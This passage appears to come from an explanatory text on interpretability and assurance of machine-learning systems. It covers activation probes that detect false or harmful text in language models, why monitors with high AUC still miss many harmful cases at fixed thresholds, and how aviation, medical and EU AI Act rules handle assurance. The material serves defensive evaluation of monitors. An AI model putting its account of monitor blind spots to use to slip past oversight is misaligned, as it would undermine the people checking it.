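Rounding each concept to yes or no removes the information in the decimals, but it can lower accuracy, and a long list of yes-or-no answers can still encode something extra. Leakage also makes corrections less reliable, because a doctor who changes 0.92 to 1 erases the hidden hospital signal along with the error. A bottleneck therefore shows only what the designers named the intermediate numbers, and researchers still have to test what the numbers contain.

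### Monitoring concepts in a language model

Researchers can also leave a network unchanged and look for selected concepts in its activations. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used the average gradient outer product (AGOP) to detect false or harmful text in language models. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect texts with labels for the concept, such as "contains a made-up fact" or "does not".
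2. Run each text through the language model and record every layer's activations at the last token.
3. For each layer, train a recursive feature machine to predict the label, and keep the leading eigenvectors of its AGOP as directions.
4. Measure the activations along these directions and train a final model on the measurements from all layers.

The table gives accuracy on four tests of hallucination, the production of false statements, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Each kind of probe was tried on all layers and on the single best layer, and the table shows the better result. For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o, a strong general model at the time, to judge the texts directly.

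| Task | With AGOP | Logistic probes | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, false answers to questions | 93.8% | 93.5% | 65.2% |
| FAVA, text with at least one false statement | 68.4% | 61.4% | 66.9% |
| HaluEval-Wild, six types of risky question | 70.2% | 67.9% | 46.2% |
| Directions from HaluEval questions, applied to general text | 84.6% | 81.8% | — |

On HaluEval, nearly all the advantage over GPT-4o comes from training a probe on activations, since plain logistic probes did almost as well as the AGOP method. The AGOP helped more on FAVA and on general text, although the uncertainty on FAVA is about four points. The probes had labelled examples from each benchmark, so they could have learned how its false answers tend to be worded. The result on general text makes it less likely that this explains the whole advantage.

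Beaglehole and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well detectors identified harmful requests and toxic or untruthful text. The score is high only if a detector finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, the best probe on a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.850 and GPT-4o scored 0.127. On ToxicChat, a specialised classifier (0.772) scored slightly higher than the best probe (0.754).

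### From a good ranking to a useful alarm

A monitor needs a score threshold for raising an alarm, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee that a useful one exists. Suppose 10% of harmless texts score higher than every harmful one, and the other 90% score lower. The AUC is 0.90, but any threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless texts will miss every harmful one.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found that monitors with high AUCs can still miss many positive cases when their thresholds are fixed before the test. On two benchmarks, monitors with AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935 caught only 64% and 72% of positive cases at thresholds meant to give 5% false alarms. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, a monitor with an AUC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 positive cases. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms on AgentDojo gave 18.7% to 20.0%.

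A fourth benchmark had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. Even with no false alarms, that is too few to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 10%. A monitor with a true rate of 10% would still have about a 9% chance of raising no alarm on 23 cases.

How well a probe works on unfamiliar text also depends on its training examples. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) tested probes on 14 sets of conversations from sources that differed from the training data. Reducing the training set from 590 to 80 examples lowered AUC by a few hundredths for probes that detect high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but by up to 0.21 for probes that detect whether a model had followed its instructions. A developer therefore can't assume that the number of examples that was enough for one concept will be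 enough for another.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's models also performed poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations. A probe can be a useful extra check, but a developer should measure its false alarms and missed cases on the kind of traffic it will monitor, and measure them again when the traffic changes.

### What regulators require

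Aviation regulators traditionally expect developers to trace each part of a program to a written requirement. Nobody can do this for a network's individual weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore developed learning assurance, which applies the same discipline to the training process. Under its 2024 guidance, developers define the conditions in which the system must work, such as a range of altitudes and weather. They show that their data cover these conditions, keep the test data separate, and document how they trained the model. They then check the model's performance and stability, and repeat these checks after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware.

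In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software for a stated use. Most AI devices reach the market after their makers show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which often doesn't require a new clinical trial. The FDA's principles for machine learning, published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021, call for test data independent of the training data, data from patients who represent the intended users, and monitoring after release. Makers can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future updates that states what will change, how they will test the changes, and what risks the changes create.

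The EU's AI Act covers many fields. For high-risk systems, Articles 9 to 15 require risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Users must be able to interpret the output well enough to use it properly, but the provider doesn't have to explain every weight.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. Cooley notes that an amending law has been in force since 27 July 2026. According to the law firm VdA, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, lists hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement as stand-alone uses, and medical devices as regulated products.

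All three approaches would prompt useful questions about the pneumonia detector, especially whether its data represented the hospitals that would use it. But a maker could document the dataset thoroughly and still miss the metal marker, so the quality of the tests matters more than the amount of documentation.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

The pneumonia detector also shows how the kinds of evidence differ.

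| Evidence | Claim it can support | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Test on new patients | The error rate on patients from the same source | Its accuracy at other hospitals |
| Probe | The activations contain information about the hospital | Whether the diagnosis depends on it |
| Formal proof | The diagnosis stays the same for every small change to a given image | Whether the diagnosis is right |
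| Theory of training | Networks tend to learn strong correlations early | Which features this network learned |

A test can support a precise claim about a system's error rate only if the test cases are a random sample of those the system will be used on. If a detector makes no errors on 3,000 such cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.1%, since a rate of 0.1% would produce a perfect record only 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million cases without an error. If the hospital using the detector buys a new scanner, neither calculation applies, because the new images may differ from those in the test.

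A probe's result is stronger evidence when researchers also change the activations and observe the effect, as in the tissue-image experiment. That experiment supports the claim that disease information is largely separate from hospital information, though only for that model and task.

A detector that identifies the hospital could still pass formal verification, because its answer might be stable but wrong. A compact proof of high average accuracy on the pooled images would not have exposed the shortcut either, because the shortcut made the detector more accurate on those images.

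Theory is most useful for deciding what to test. Networks learn strong correlations early, so a large difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals is a warning sign even before training begins. But theory could not show that this detector used the difference, so Zech and colleagues had to change the rates and train it again.
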